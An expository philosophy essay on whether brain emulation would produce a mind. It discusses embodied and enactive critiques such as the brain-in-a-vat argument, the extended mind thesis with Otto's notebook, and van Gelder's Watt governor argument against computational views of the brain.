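Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue for the enactive view without relying on how people learn to perceive. They reconsider a thought experiment in which a brain floats in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer sends it the signals it would normally receive from its body. Many philosophers find it obvious that this brain would have the same experiences as before, and conclude that consciousness does not require the rest of the body. Following a suggestion by Daniel Dennett, Thompson and Cosmelli ask what someone would have to build to make the vat work.

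The builders would first have to keep the brain alive. It needs a blood supply and a surrounding fluid to support it and carry away waste. Blood flow would have to vary with brain activity, because active neurons need more blood than inactive ones. Real blood vessels adjust the supply region by region, and brain scanners such as fMRI depend on this adjustment. Artificial vessels would therefore have to be about as sophisticated as real ones, and the pump would have to keep oxygen, glucose, salts and proteins at the right concentrations as the brain's demands changed.

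In an ordinary body, other organs do much of this work. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson 2010), an earlier version of the argument, describes how the brain obtains glucose. Support cells called astrocytes draw it from the blood near active neurons. The brain can also raise blood glucose by causing the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline while the pancreas releases less insulin. The vat would need substitutes for these organs.

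The vat would also have to respond to activity that the brain generates itself. A brain is active even without stimulation, and its needs at any moment depend on what it is doing then. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that nobody could run such a system by assessing those needs from outside. The brain and the vat would have to regulate each other. Equipment that did this would take in energy, maintain itself and correct its own imbalances, as an organism does.

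The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks this mutual regulation plays a role in consciousness. In his theory, the brain continually maps the state of the body, and a basic feeling of self arises from this mapping. He suspected that a detached brain fed realistic signals at its severed nerves would have "some mind". But he said that the experimenter supplying those signals would have created a substitute body, and would be unlikely to reproduce the way real bodily states respond to the brain's own evaluations.

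The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro found this confused. He asked why the mind wouldn't be normal if the signals were exactly right, and argued that if they can't be exactly right, the thought experiment is impossible. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that even identical signals wouldn't guarantee identical brain states, because a brain is a chaotic system. Most bodily signals also result from what the brain has just done, so matching them would require matching the brain's unpredictable activity. They think random physical noise probably makes this impossible.

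However, a mind cannot need an exact match, and neither can an emulation. Thompson and Cosmelli themselves leave open whether an imperfect match would produce some kind of consciousness.

Finally, the builders have to supply the stimulation that normally comes from the outside world. To reproduce vision, their device must stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve, synchronise with the brain's commands to move the eyes, and change the signals exactly as those movements would. Dennett argued that the fastest computer could not calculate all this, and that storing the answers in advance would fail because the possibilities multiply too quickly. Each stimulus also disturbs the brain's chemical balance, so the life-support system has to compensate immediately. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain must control the stimulating devices itself, through loops in which its outputs affect its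 inputs. They think the best and probably only way to do this is to give it real senses and limbs, "synthetic, not virtual".

A self-regulating system through which a brain senses and acts is more like a body than a vat. Thompson and Cosmelli therefore propose assuming, until someone gives good reason not to, that any vat that functions adequately will be a surrogate body. They call this a null hypothesis. The thought experiment was supposed to remove the body while leaving the brain's activity unchanged. If the activity continues only when the builders supply another body, the experiment cannot show that bodies are inessential.

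Block imagines a version without a vat, in which particles come together by chance to form a lone brain in exactly the state of yours. He holds that it would have your experience. Thompson and Cosmelli doubt that such a brain could hold together long enough to experience anything. Even if it could, they think it would have no experience, because it would lack the context that experience requires. They compare it to a disembodied stomach that goes through the same internal states as a normal one but isn't digesting, because it lacks the context that digestion requires.

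The stomach comparison explains Thompson and Cosmelli's position better than it supports it. A stomach cannot digest without food, because digestion is something that happens to food. Block and the enactivists disagree about whether experience also requires something beyond the organ, and Thompson and Cosmelli make the comparison on the assumption that consciousness is a process of regulating life.

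The enactivists' criticism of the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment is stronger, and Clark, who disagrees with them about consciousness, makes a similar one. He imagines a brain with damage to the area that handles visual motion, in a vat that makes up for the damage. The brain experiences motion, but nobody would conclude that this area plays no part in how the rest of us see things move. A complicated enough vat could make up for the loss of everything but a single neuron. So even if a vat can replace something, that thing may still have been part of the mind. The enactivists need a further argument to show that it was.

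### Being conscious of something and being conscious at all

Block's complaint about causes applies to the vat argument as well as to Noë. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that they are proposing a way to explain consciousness, not listing what it metaphysically requires. They argue that brain and body influence each other so thoroughly that no explanation that considers only neurons could succeed. In their earlier paper, they also say that nobody has a clear way to separate causes from constituents here. When every variable in a system affects every other, we can't isolate the contribution of one part, and which cause looks most important depends on what we want to explain.

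This reply weakens both sides, because if nobody can draw the line, neither Block nor the enactivists can show whether the body is merely a cause of experience or something more. Thompson and Cosmelli also accept that brain states alone might determine experience. They deny only that anyone could explain the experience, or keep the brain in those states, without a body. This is a substantial concession, because a copy with the right brain states might then have the right experiences, whatever produced those states.

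In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, Prinz sees little reason to look for the basis of experience outside the skull. Nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity matches experience in content and timing. Damage to the brain areas that represent a part of the body removes the experience of that part even though the part itself remains, while people who have lost a limb may still feel pain in it.

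Some theories of consciousness require groups of neurons to fire together with millisecond precision. Muscles and limbs have mass, so they respond too slowly to take part. Clark argues that, if these theories are right, the body can influence the process that produces experience but cannot be part of it. Following the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, he compares the body to a wall that lets the bass from a stereo through but blocks the treble. Clark accepts that notebooks can be part of the mind in the case of unconscious beliefs, but thinks the machinery of conscious experience is probably all in the head. He adds that this is true of humans as they were in 2009, and that a fast enough link between brain and machine might change it.

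Thompson and Cosmelli reply to Clark that light passes through the eye in a fraction of the time the brain takes to build up a response to it. This is true, but it doesn't answer Clark, because the slow parts he has in mind are the muscles that move the eye. They also object that he assumes an experience is an internal event, whereas they regard perceiving as a relationship with the world. Neither side can use its own definition to refute the other.

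Their remaining reply is the best, and it also answers Prinz. They distinguish being in a particular conscious state, such as seeing a face, from being conscious at all. To find the brain activity behind seeing a face, researchers might compare a person's brain activity when they see a face with their activity when they see a house. The person is awake and conscious throughout, so the comparison can show why they see a face rather than a house, but not why they are conscious. Phantom pain and millisecond timing likewise concern what a conscious person experiences at a given moment. Being awake or dreaming is a background condition that changes much more slowly, so the body could take part in it despite being slow.

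Thompson and Cosmelli think that this background condition depends on structures below the cortex, which also help to regulate the body and are densely connected to it. That makes a bodily contribution plausible, but these structures are inside the skull. A supporter of emulation can say that they produce consciousness and that the body merely supplies them and sends them signals. Thompson and Cosmelli admit that nobody knows whether the hormonal and immune systems are part of the minimal basis of consciousness or only affect it from outside. The enactive hypothesis is therefore still worth considering, but calling it the null hypothesis doesn't make it more probable than its rival. Patients whose brains have lost much of their contact with their bodies provide a more direct test than an imagined brain in a vat.

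### What the argument requires of an emulation

The vat argument concerns a living brain kept in artificial equipment. An emulated brain is itself artificial and needs no real oxygen or glucose, so the life-support problem becomes a question of what to model. If Thompson and Cosmelli are right, a body model cannot just supply hormones and heartbeats on a fixed schedule. Activity in the simulated brain would have to alter the simulated blood supply and glands from moment to moment, and those changes would have to affect the brain in return. The 2008 roadmap's proposal to let exertion affect blood oxygen is a small step toward this.

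Thompson and Cosmelli use "body" to mean a system that sustains itself and controls its own sensing and acting in the outside world. They require a body "sufficiently like ours in its functional organization", but say explicitly that it need not be made of similar material. Chalmers could seemingly accept this, as long as supporters of emulation included the body in the organization they copied.

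Whether a simulated body qualifies depends on what it means for a system to sustain itself. The abstract version of Thompson and Stapleton's two characterizations of autonomy requires processes that depend on one another and form a unit "in whatever domain they exist". A sufficiently detailed simulated body could satisfy it, because its heart and lungs would supply each other and the whole system would collapse if either stopped. Froese and Ziemke note that autopoiesis has been associated with computer simulation since its inception, and Varela wanted the general notion of autonomy to cover more than chemistry.

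But Thompson and Stapleton also give a physical characterization, which requires an autonomous system to manage the flow of matter and energy through itself. The simulated body doesn't do that. The computer draws its power from the mains, technicians repair it, and it would keep running if the simulated person died. Jonas would call it a machine that exists whether or not it is doing anything. A supporter of emulation could answer that the relevant system is the simulated organism rather than the computer, and that the organism would cease to exist. Whether that organism is alive in the relevant sense depends on whether a simulated process can ever be a real instance of that process.

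A good simulation can meet the demand for similar functional organization if "functional organization" means a pattern of dependence, but not if it means physically keeping oneself in existence. Thompson and Cosmelli's definition fits either reading, but only the second, stricter one excludes emulation on an ordinary computer. To defend the stricter reading, an enactivist has to explain why the risk of physical breakdown gives a mind something that the same pattern would lack without that risk. Jonas's remarks about concern come closest to an explanation, but Froese and Ziemke have conceded that those remarks fall short of a proof.

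The demand that senses and limbs be synthetic rather than virtual is harder to justify. Thompson and Cosmelli derive it from the brain's need to control its own stimulation, and they cite work in computational neuroscience showing that adaptive behaviour arises when nervous system and body continually affect each other. But virtual limbs in a closed loop, like the one in the 2008 roadmap, can provide both that control and that mutual influence.

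Dennett's point about computing power doesn't apply to emulations either. With a living brain, a computer has to work out what the eyes should be seeing as fast as the brain runs, but it can pause an emulated brain between one moment and the next to do the calculation. The computer can calculate each answer after the brain has acted, so it doesn't have to store every possible answer in advance. The virtual scene also doesn't have to copy a real one perfectly, because Thompson and Cosmelli ask only for stimulation that matches the normal kind "sufficiently well".

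The remaining reason to rule out virtual limbs is the idea that perceiving is a relationship with the actual world. If so, an emulation in a virtual room would not be perceiving a room, but it might still be conscious. Thompson and Cosmelli themselves count dreaming as a form of consciousness, and a dreamer is not perceiving the places in the dream. They could reply that the dreamer still has a living body, but that reply depends on the demand for self-maintenance and is not a separate objection to virtual limbs. Engineers could also connect the emulation to a robot, which would let it interact with the actual world.

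### Whether an upload would be the same person

Some people hope to survive the death of their bodies through a use of emulation they call mind uploading. Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, argues that this hope conflicts with the embodied view of the mind because of what uploading assumes. It assumes that a mind could be reduced to a formal pattern, independent of any matter, and still be one particular mind that we could identify and follow from place to place. This differs from the usual explanations of the conflict, since in Cappuccio's view the problem has nothing to do with functionalism or computationalism and only secondarily concerns whether an artificial system could be conscious.

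This is a substantial assumption because two things can share a pattern and still be distinct. Two copies of a novel contain the same text, but you can't tell from the text which copy is yours. Similarly, if technicians ran one brain scan on two computers, both emulations would remember your childhood and expect to continue your life. They would still be two minds, and you couldn't tell from their shared pattern which of them, if either, was you. On the embodied view as Cappuccio describes it, which mind something is depends on the details of its physical constituents.

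Metabolism constantly replaces the matter in a body, so enactivists can't say that a person is that matter. For Jonas, an organism stays the same individual through its continuous activity. An enactivist would therefore have to explain why copying a brain into a computer breaks that continuity when years of eating and breathing do not. The difference is easy to see if the scan destroys the brain and a program starts elsewhere a month later, but less clear if surgeons replace the body's parts one at a time while the person goes on living. Cappuccio asks whether the embodied view can refute the assumption behind uploading, and gradual replacement would be the hardest case for it.

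This dispute matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to have their brain scanned. If the embodied view is right, they might die during the procedure and the emulation might be a new mind with their memories. The dispute matters much less to the prospects for AGI, because an AGI doesn't have to preserve anyone's identity.

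## The case that minds extend into tools and surroundings

A brain scan records only what is in the skull. If some of a person's memories are in a notebook, even a perfect copy of the brain will leave them out. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a notebook can hold memories, because tools and surroundings are literally parts of a person's mind when the person uses them in the right way. Chalmers also defends emulation. A footnote lists the two authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first.

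### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument with three players of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Each player needs to know whether a shape will fit. The first rotates it in imagination, and the second presses a button that rotates it on the screen. The third, in some future world, has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. Using the implant seems to be as much a part of thinking as using one's imagination. The button does the same job as the implant and differs only in being outside the head. Treating that difference as decisive would assume that thinking happens only inside the head, which is the claim in dispute.

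Real players use the button in this way. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in imagination but only about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to position it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to make thinking easier.

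Clark and Chalmers generalize from such cases with what philosophers now call the parity principle. According to this principle, when part of the world does something we would count without hesitation as part of thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

Someone could accept this about rotating shapes and still hold that beliefs are only in the brain, so Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this before she recalled it, because it was already in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had his belief before he looked up the address.

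One could say instead that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does. We don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents would be relevant.
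- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously accepted something in the past for it to count as a belief, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing. They are more confident that the remaining differences between Otto and Inga are shallow. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, but Inga keeps her beliefs even when she is asleep and can't use them. Otto has to see the words on the page, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* also sees his memories displayed in front of him, and they are still memories.

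Finally, Clark and Chalmers imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. Since Otto and Twin Otto have the same brain states but different beliefs, they conclude that the belief is not simply in the head.

### Emulating Otto without his notebook

Suppose technicians scan Otto's brain, run an accurate emulation of it in a robot body, and leave the notebook in a drawer. The emulated Otto hears about the exhibition, wants to go, and reaches for a notebook he doesn't have. On Clark and Chalmers's view, he no longer believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, and he has lost everything else that Otto kept only on paper. But he can see, talk and reason as well as Otto could, he remembers whatever Otto's brain still remembered, and he has the habit of writing things down. Otto would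 be in the same position if someone stole his notebook, and we would still say he had a mind.

Even a better scan of Otto's brain wouldn't show whether his notebook put the museum on 53rd Street or 51st, because Twin Otto's brain would produce exactly the same emulation. The language model trained on a person's diary had the opposite problem, since it had the writing but not the brain.

If the technicians now hand over the notebook, the emulated Otto can look up the address and set off. He consults the notebook as often as Otto did, finds entries as easily and trusts them as readily. If he lives in a virtual world, a digital copy works as well, because the notebook's role doesn't depend on it being paper. A copy also leaves the original notebook for the original Otto, if he is still alive.

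The emulation may not meet the requirement of past acceptance, because the original Otto accepted the address and wrote it down before the emulation existed. But the original Otto also formed all the memories in the emulated brain, so anyone who counts those as the emulation's own has no special reason to exclude the notebook.

The missing notebook therefore casts much more doubt on whether the technicians have copied Otto's mind than on whether they have made a mind. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it counts against calling the result an "individual" emulation, which must keep most of one person's memories. Clark and Chalmers regard Otto himself as a system of organism and external resources, and they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, throwing away the notebook could wrong Otto in the same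 way as deleting part of his scan.

Some extensions would be harder to copy. Clark and Chalmers think that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could, in principle, store some of the other's beliefs. If a wife stored some of her husband's beliefs, technicians could not copy that part of his mind without copying part of hers, but they could leave those beliefs with her and let the emulated husband talk to her.

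### Why the thesis is an awkward objection to emulation

The objection to emulation succeeds only if there is something that no artificial substitute could replace. Otto's notebook is already an artificial substitute for damaged brain tissue, and Clark and Chalmers say it works well enough to hold his beliefs. If paper can do this, it is hard to see why a silicon substitute couldn't do it too.

Wheeler's *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (2010) points out that the parity principle assumes the same mental state can exist in two forms, one wholly inside the head and one partly outside it. This is a case of multiple realizability, and functionalism is the usual reason for accepting it. Functionalist definitions usually refer to sensory inputs and bodily behaviour, which seems to put the mind's boundary at the surface of the body. Wheeler instead defines mental states by the inputs and outputs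 of the whole system, wherever its edges are.

Wheeler admits that, without functionalism, someone could answer the parity principle by saying that the material matters. Rotating a shape would count as thinking when neurons did it but not when a computer did, even if the results were identical. But a critic who uses this reply against emulation also gives up the main argument for extended minds.

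Chalmers can consistently defend both the extended mind thesis and his argument that silicon can be conscious, because he and Clark argue only that beliefs can extend beyond the head and allow that experiences may depend entirely on what is inside it. Some people even use the thesis to support uploading. *Artificial intelligence, extended cognition, and the narratives of cyberimmortality* describes how the thesis has come to lend legitimacy to hopes of digital immortality.

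Another argument for extended minds relies less on parity. According to *Enacting Media*, "second wave" theorists hold that tools become part of thinking because they complement the brain, doing things it does badly or can't do at all. Clark and Chalmers similarly suggest that children's brains develop around language and the other tools they learn with. This gives engineers a practical reason to supply an emulation with the tools the original brain developed with, but it doesn't show that software couldn't have a mind.

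Enactivists can object to emulation more directly because they reject this kind of functionalism. For them, using a notebook as Otto does would not give a machine an organism's concerns. Wheeler notes that extended functionalism conflicts with any view that human thought can't be separated from the details of the human body. In a later paper, *The Revolution will not be Optimised*, he adds that the most radical version of 4E cognition would have to reject representations as well as the idea that thought is all in the head. Otto's case doesn't challenge representations, since his notebook is full of them.

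### Parts of the mind or aids to it

Many critics of the extended mind accept that Otto relies on his notebook but deny that it is part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a close connection to something doesn't make a thing part of it. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of ignoring this distinction, which they call the "coupling-constitution fallacy". Block used the same distinction between causes and constituents against Noë.

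In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark agrees that pencils don't think. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, but it belongs to a system that does. The conditions on Otto's notebook are supposed to pick out the kind of coupling that makes something part of such a system. Clark therefore avoids the simple fallacy of treating anything coupled to a mind as part of it, but he still has to show that his conditions are the right ones.

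Adams and Aizawa say instead that cognition consists of particular kinds of causal process involving "non-derived" content. Words and stop signs have derived content, because they mean what they do by social convention. A thought about a dog has non-derived content, because its meaning doesn't depend on any such convention. Otto's notebook contains only words, so it seems to fail this test.

Clark answers the argument about content by imagining Martians who store exact images of written pages in their brains and read them later. We would count those images as part of the Martians' memory, although the words in them get their meanings from convention. Clark adds that when Otto reads his notebook, the whole process includes plenty of brain states with non-derived content. This seems a good answer. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information differently from notebooks and gadgets,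 and that tools differ too much from one another for a single science to cover both minds and tools. They base this conclusion on current evidence and don't claim to prove that minds could never extend.

On Adams and Aizawa's view, a good copy of Otto's brain would copy all of his mind, and the notebook would be a useful accessory. The emulation's states would still need non-derived content. Programmers would decide which numbers stood for each neuron's voltage, but they wouldn't have to decide, or even know, which pattern of activity was the thought of the museum. Adams and Aizawa make a similar point about living brains, where nobody can pick out a state and assign it a meaning. They mention several theories of how such states get their meanings. On a causal theory like Jerry Fodor's, an emulation might need the right causal connections to the things it thought about.

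Another of their arguments is a greater threat to emulation. Wheeler quotes a principle from their 2008 book, that lower-level processes should be roughly as distinctive as the higher-level processes they realize. Because thinking is so distinctive, they conjecture that only neurons are in fact organized in a way that produces it. The same computer circuits can run an emulation or a spreadsheet, so the principle would count against silicon as well as paper. As a counterexample, Wheeler points out that the enzymes that break down alcohol in vertebrates and fruit flies have unrelated structures and use different chemical reactions. The principle therefore isn't a general law, although thinking could still depend on its material in a way that breaking down alcohol does not.

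Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that embedded cognition can explain the same facts with a less radical change to our idea of the mind. Suppose you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room. You can look for signs of life instead of comparing everything you see with a detailed mental picture of your friend. The surroundings make your brain's task easier, but that is no reason to call the room part of your mind. Similarly, a historian can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without studying the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

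Rupert also challenges the conditions for counting the entries in Otto's notebook as beliefs. Anyone with a phone can call directory assistance, get a number easily and accept it without question. If those conditions were enough, Otto would already believe the correct phone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. Requiring past acceptance avoids this result, because Otto has never considered most of those numbers. But Rupert thinks this requirement undermines the thesis, because it gives a special role to what happens inside the organism, whose boundary the thesis was supposed to show has no special importance.

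The directory example is a good reason to keep the requirement of past acceptance. Keeping it seems to weaken Clark's position less than Rupert suggests. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's later view that human cognition "is organism centered even when it is not organism bound", with the brain as its core and currently its most active element. If so, an emulator who copies only the brain has copied the most important part.

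Rupert's other main argument, as Wheeler reports it, is about the details of human memory. People learn pairs of words better when they make up their own connection between the words, which psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who looked up the pairs in a notebook, where an experimenter had written connecting sentences beside them, would get no such advantage. Rupert concludes that notebooks and human memory are different kinds of thing. Wheeler asks us to imagine a person whose brain stored and retrieved information normally but did not show the generation effect. Psychologists would find this person fascinating, but they wouldn't say the person had no memory.

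Rupert and Wheeler disagree about how closely something must resemble human memory to count as memory. An accurate emulation would meet even a strict standard that excludes the notebook, because its simulated neurons would interact as the originals did and so produce the generation effect. The choice of standard matters more for brain-inspired AI. A system that stored and recalled facts perfectly but had none of the quirks of human memory would have a memory by Wheeler's standard but might not by Rupert's.

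The embedded view still gives emulators a reason to copy more than the brain. Rupert discusses Daniel Dennett's example of elderly people who can look after themselves at home but not in an institution, because their homes are full of familiar landmarks and reminders. Dennett says moving them separates them from parts of their minds. Rupert thinks it is enough to say they have lost things their minds relied on. An emulated person might have the same trouble in an unfamiliar virtual flat, and copying their old flat would be the remedy whichever description is correct.

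### Intelligence spread over people and machines

For Clark and Chalmers, an extended mind normally belongs to one person. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen goes much further. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, he denies that intelligence could arise in a closed system and argues that superhuman intelligence can emerge only as a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain".

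In a 2012 reply to commentators on his singularity paper, Chalmers answers Heylighen. If bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, he says, engineers can build them in by giving an AI a robot body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. They could also emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. This would take more computing power, and Chalmers allows an extra century for it, though he admits his dates are rough guesses. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow the growth of machine intelligence until it levelled off. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason is that values require a rich environment, and that an AI could have one.

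This is a good answer to the charge that an AI would be closed off from the world, but it doesn't settle whether superhuman intelligence has to be distributed. Chalmers doesn't mention the Global Brain or the extended mind thesis, which he helped to invent. An AI that operated among other intelligent machines might be part of a distributed intelligence, much as AI agents already rely on other software. Heylighen could take that as partial support, but he would still need to explain why the network must include people. The need for contact with the world doesn't explain it, since a machine could have that contact through its own sensors. A machine that far surpassed people without their help would refute his claim.

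*Extended Cognition and the Internet* describes a further possibility, in which the Internet lets a machine be the centre of an extended system, with people as its extensions. Someone who accepts the parity principle has no obvious reason to rule this out.

### Generative AI as part of a human mind

In May 2025 Clark published a paper in *Nature Communications* on generative AI, which produces text and images. According to the podcast episode *Extending minds with generative AI*, the paper places these systems in a longer history of people thinking with the help of things outside their heads. Clark's condition for counting such a system as part of someone's mind resembles the one for Otto. The blogger Stephen Downes quotes an interview in which Clark says that outside information counts if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows. Clark expects people to get used to extending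 their minds with personalized AI.

Personalization matters because it helps an AI system meet the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. A general chatbot is always available and easy to consult, but most of what it could produce is new to the user, so it is more like directory assistance, and a sensible user doesn't accept its answers automatically. An AI assistant that stores a person's own notes and plans, and returns them when needed, comes much closer to Otto's case.

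Relying on such systems carries risks. According to New Scientist, Clark regards the change as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that power cuts or cyberattacks could leave people without services their minds have extended into. Clark and Chalmers had also asked whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone else put in his notebook, and left the question open. The New Scientist article describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada that bears on this question. Volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it, and when a word they had not typed appeared in the list, they were highly confident that it had been there all along.

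If someone who depends on a personal AI assistant later has their brain scanned, the emulation will need access to the assistant or a copy of its records, just as the emulated Otto needs his notebook. The assistant can fill this role whether or not it has a mind of its own, since Otto's notebook has none.

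## The case that brains do not work like computers

Clark and Chalmers moved part of the mind out of the head without asking whether thinking is computation. Other critics of emulation do ask, and they make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The brain does not compute.
- No computer could reproduce the brain's behaviour.
- A computer that did reproduce the brain's behaviour would still not have a mind.

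These claims are independent, and only the claim about reproducing behaviour directly threatens intelligent performance.

### A steam engine that regulates itself

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a well-known case against computation in the brain in his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* His main example comes from eighteenth-century steam engineering. Factory machinery needs a steady speed, but a steam engine speeds up when its load drops or its steam pressure rises, so the valve that admits steam needs constant adjustment.

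A computing governor would adjust the steam valve in steps. It would measure the speed of the flywheel, the heavy wheel that the engine turns, and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Such a device has symbols that stand for speed and pressure, rules for manipulating them, and separate parts for measuring, calculating and acting. Van Gelder thought a device with one of these features would normally have the others.

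James Watt's centrifugal governor does the same job without any of them. A vertical spindle, geared to the flywheel, carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing out and up. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the valve, and the engine slows down. If it slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

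Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give a standard equation for the arms:

d²ψ/dt² = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) dψ/dt

Here ψ is the angle between each arm and the spindle, t is time, ω is the flywheel's speed of rotation, and n is the gear ratio, so the spindle turns at speed nω. The constants are the acceleration due to gravity g, the arm length l, the mass of each ball m, and a friction constant b. The left-hand side is the rate at which the arms' angular speed changes. The terms on the right represent the spin pushing the arms outwards, gravity pulling them down, and friction slowing their swing. With arms half a metre long at 60 degrees to the spindle, the forces balance when the spindle turns about once a second.

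The engine has its own equation:

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. G is the turning force of the load, and k is a constant that relates the position of the arms to the engine's turning force. As the arms rise, cos ψ falls and the engine pushes less hard. The flywheel's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the arms' angle appears in the equation for the flywheel, so each continually affects the other, and the governor has no separate steps for measuring and calculating.

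Van Gelder proposed that minds may be more like Watt's governor than a digital computer. Thinking would then be continuous change in many quantities that affect one another. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how such quantities change over time, would describe it best.

Some critics say the governor does contain symbols. According to the psychologist François Tonneau, the philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the flywheel. Baltieri and colleagues give a reason to discount such descriptions. They treat the governor as an agent that predicts the angle of its own arms and moves the valve to reduce its prediction errors. With a few assumptions, the resulting equations match the standard one for the engine near its steady speed. But they point out that we could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.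 They conclude that the predictive model is an observer's description and need not exist inside the machine. Similarly, a computational description that fits the brain does not prove that the brain computes.

Eliasmith (1997) objects in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* that van Gelder uses "computation" too narrowly, to mean only the manipulation of symbols. Researchers who model the brain as a network of simple units also say that the brain computes. Two of them, Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, define a computer as a physical device whose states interact causally to produce further states. By that definition, Watt's governor would seem to be a computer too. Whether the brain computes therefore depends heavily on how broadly "computation" is defined.

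Eliasmith also doubts that we can learn much about minds from the governor. A Turing machine, the idealized computer that mathematicians use to define computation, specifies an exact class of systems, while the governor is only an analogy. Van Gelder's evidence that the analogy extends to high-level thought was a mathematical model of decision-making, but the decision it modelled was whether to eat, and its developers described the model as computational.

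Watt's governor keeps an engine's speed steady without calculating anything, although the task seems to require calculation. This does not show that brains work the same way, because brains also do much harder things, such as planning a journey.

Even if van Gelder is right about brains, a computer can simulate them, just as it can simulate the governor. The program starts with the arms' angle, the speed of their swing and the speed of the flywheel. It uses the equations to work out how much each will change in the next thousandth of a second, adds the changes, and repeats. Shorter steps generally make the result more accurate. Van Gelder himself wrote in 1998 that digital computers can calculate the behaviour of systems that are not digital computers. He limited his hypothesis to natural minds and took no position on artificial ones. His argument therefore doesn't rule out an emulation that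 performs like a brain, has mental states or is conscious. It weakens only one reason for expecting an emulation to have a mind, which is that the brain is already a computer.

### Whether a computer could reproduce a brain's behaviour

Eliasmith suggests a clearer version of van Gelder's proposal, that minds have complex dynamics which a Turing machine cannot effectively capture. This claim is much stronger, and the governor does not support it, because a computer can capture the governor's dynamics very well.

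Digital computers can only approximate some processes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, mentions continuous quantities, random events and chaotic systems. With random processes, computers can reproduce the distribution of outcomes but not a particular run. A program can simulate a die that lands on six a sixth of the time, but it can't predict the next roll of a real die.

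The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the mathematics of complex systems makes AGI impossible. Brain and body together form a system that constantly takes in energy, changes the way its own parts interact, and responds differently in different contexts. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to predict or reproduce its behaviour, except in narrow respects. They conclude that no computer will match human intelligence, because computers can run only mathematical models.

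They emphasize that complex systems are not ergodic. If you watch an ergodic system, such as a gas in a sealed box, for long enough, you can learn how likely each of its states is, because the odds stay the same. But a conversation changes the people in it, so records of their past conversations are an imperfect guide to the next one.

A supporter of emulation can reply, as Sandberg and Bostrom did about chaos, that the model only has to behave as a noisy brain typically would, without predicting exactly what that brain will do on a particular occasion. A climate model can simulate a realistic English winter even though it can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year.

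This is a good answer to the demand for exact prediction, but it doesn't address systematic errors. Suppose an emulation's rule for strengthening synapses makes habits form five percent too fast. Nobody would notice on the first day, but after ten simulated years the emulated person might be far more rigid than the original could have become. Such an error would be hard to detect, because researchers can't rerun the original person's life to compare it with the model. They would have to test the emulation's parts, or short stretches of its behaviour, and hope that small errors didn't build up.

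The point about ergodicity applies mainly to models fitted to someone's past behaviour, such as the language model trained on a diary. An emulation's behaviour comes from rules for its parts, and those rules can stay the same while the person changes. For example, a bereavement may make someone act very differently without changing the chemistry their neurons follow.

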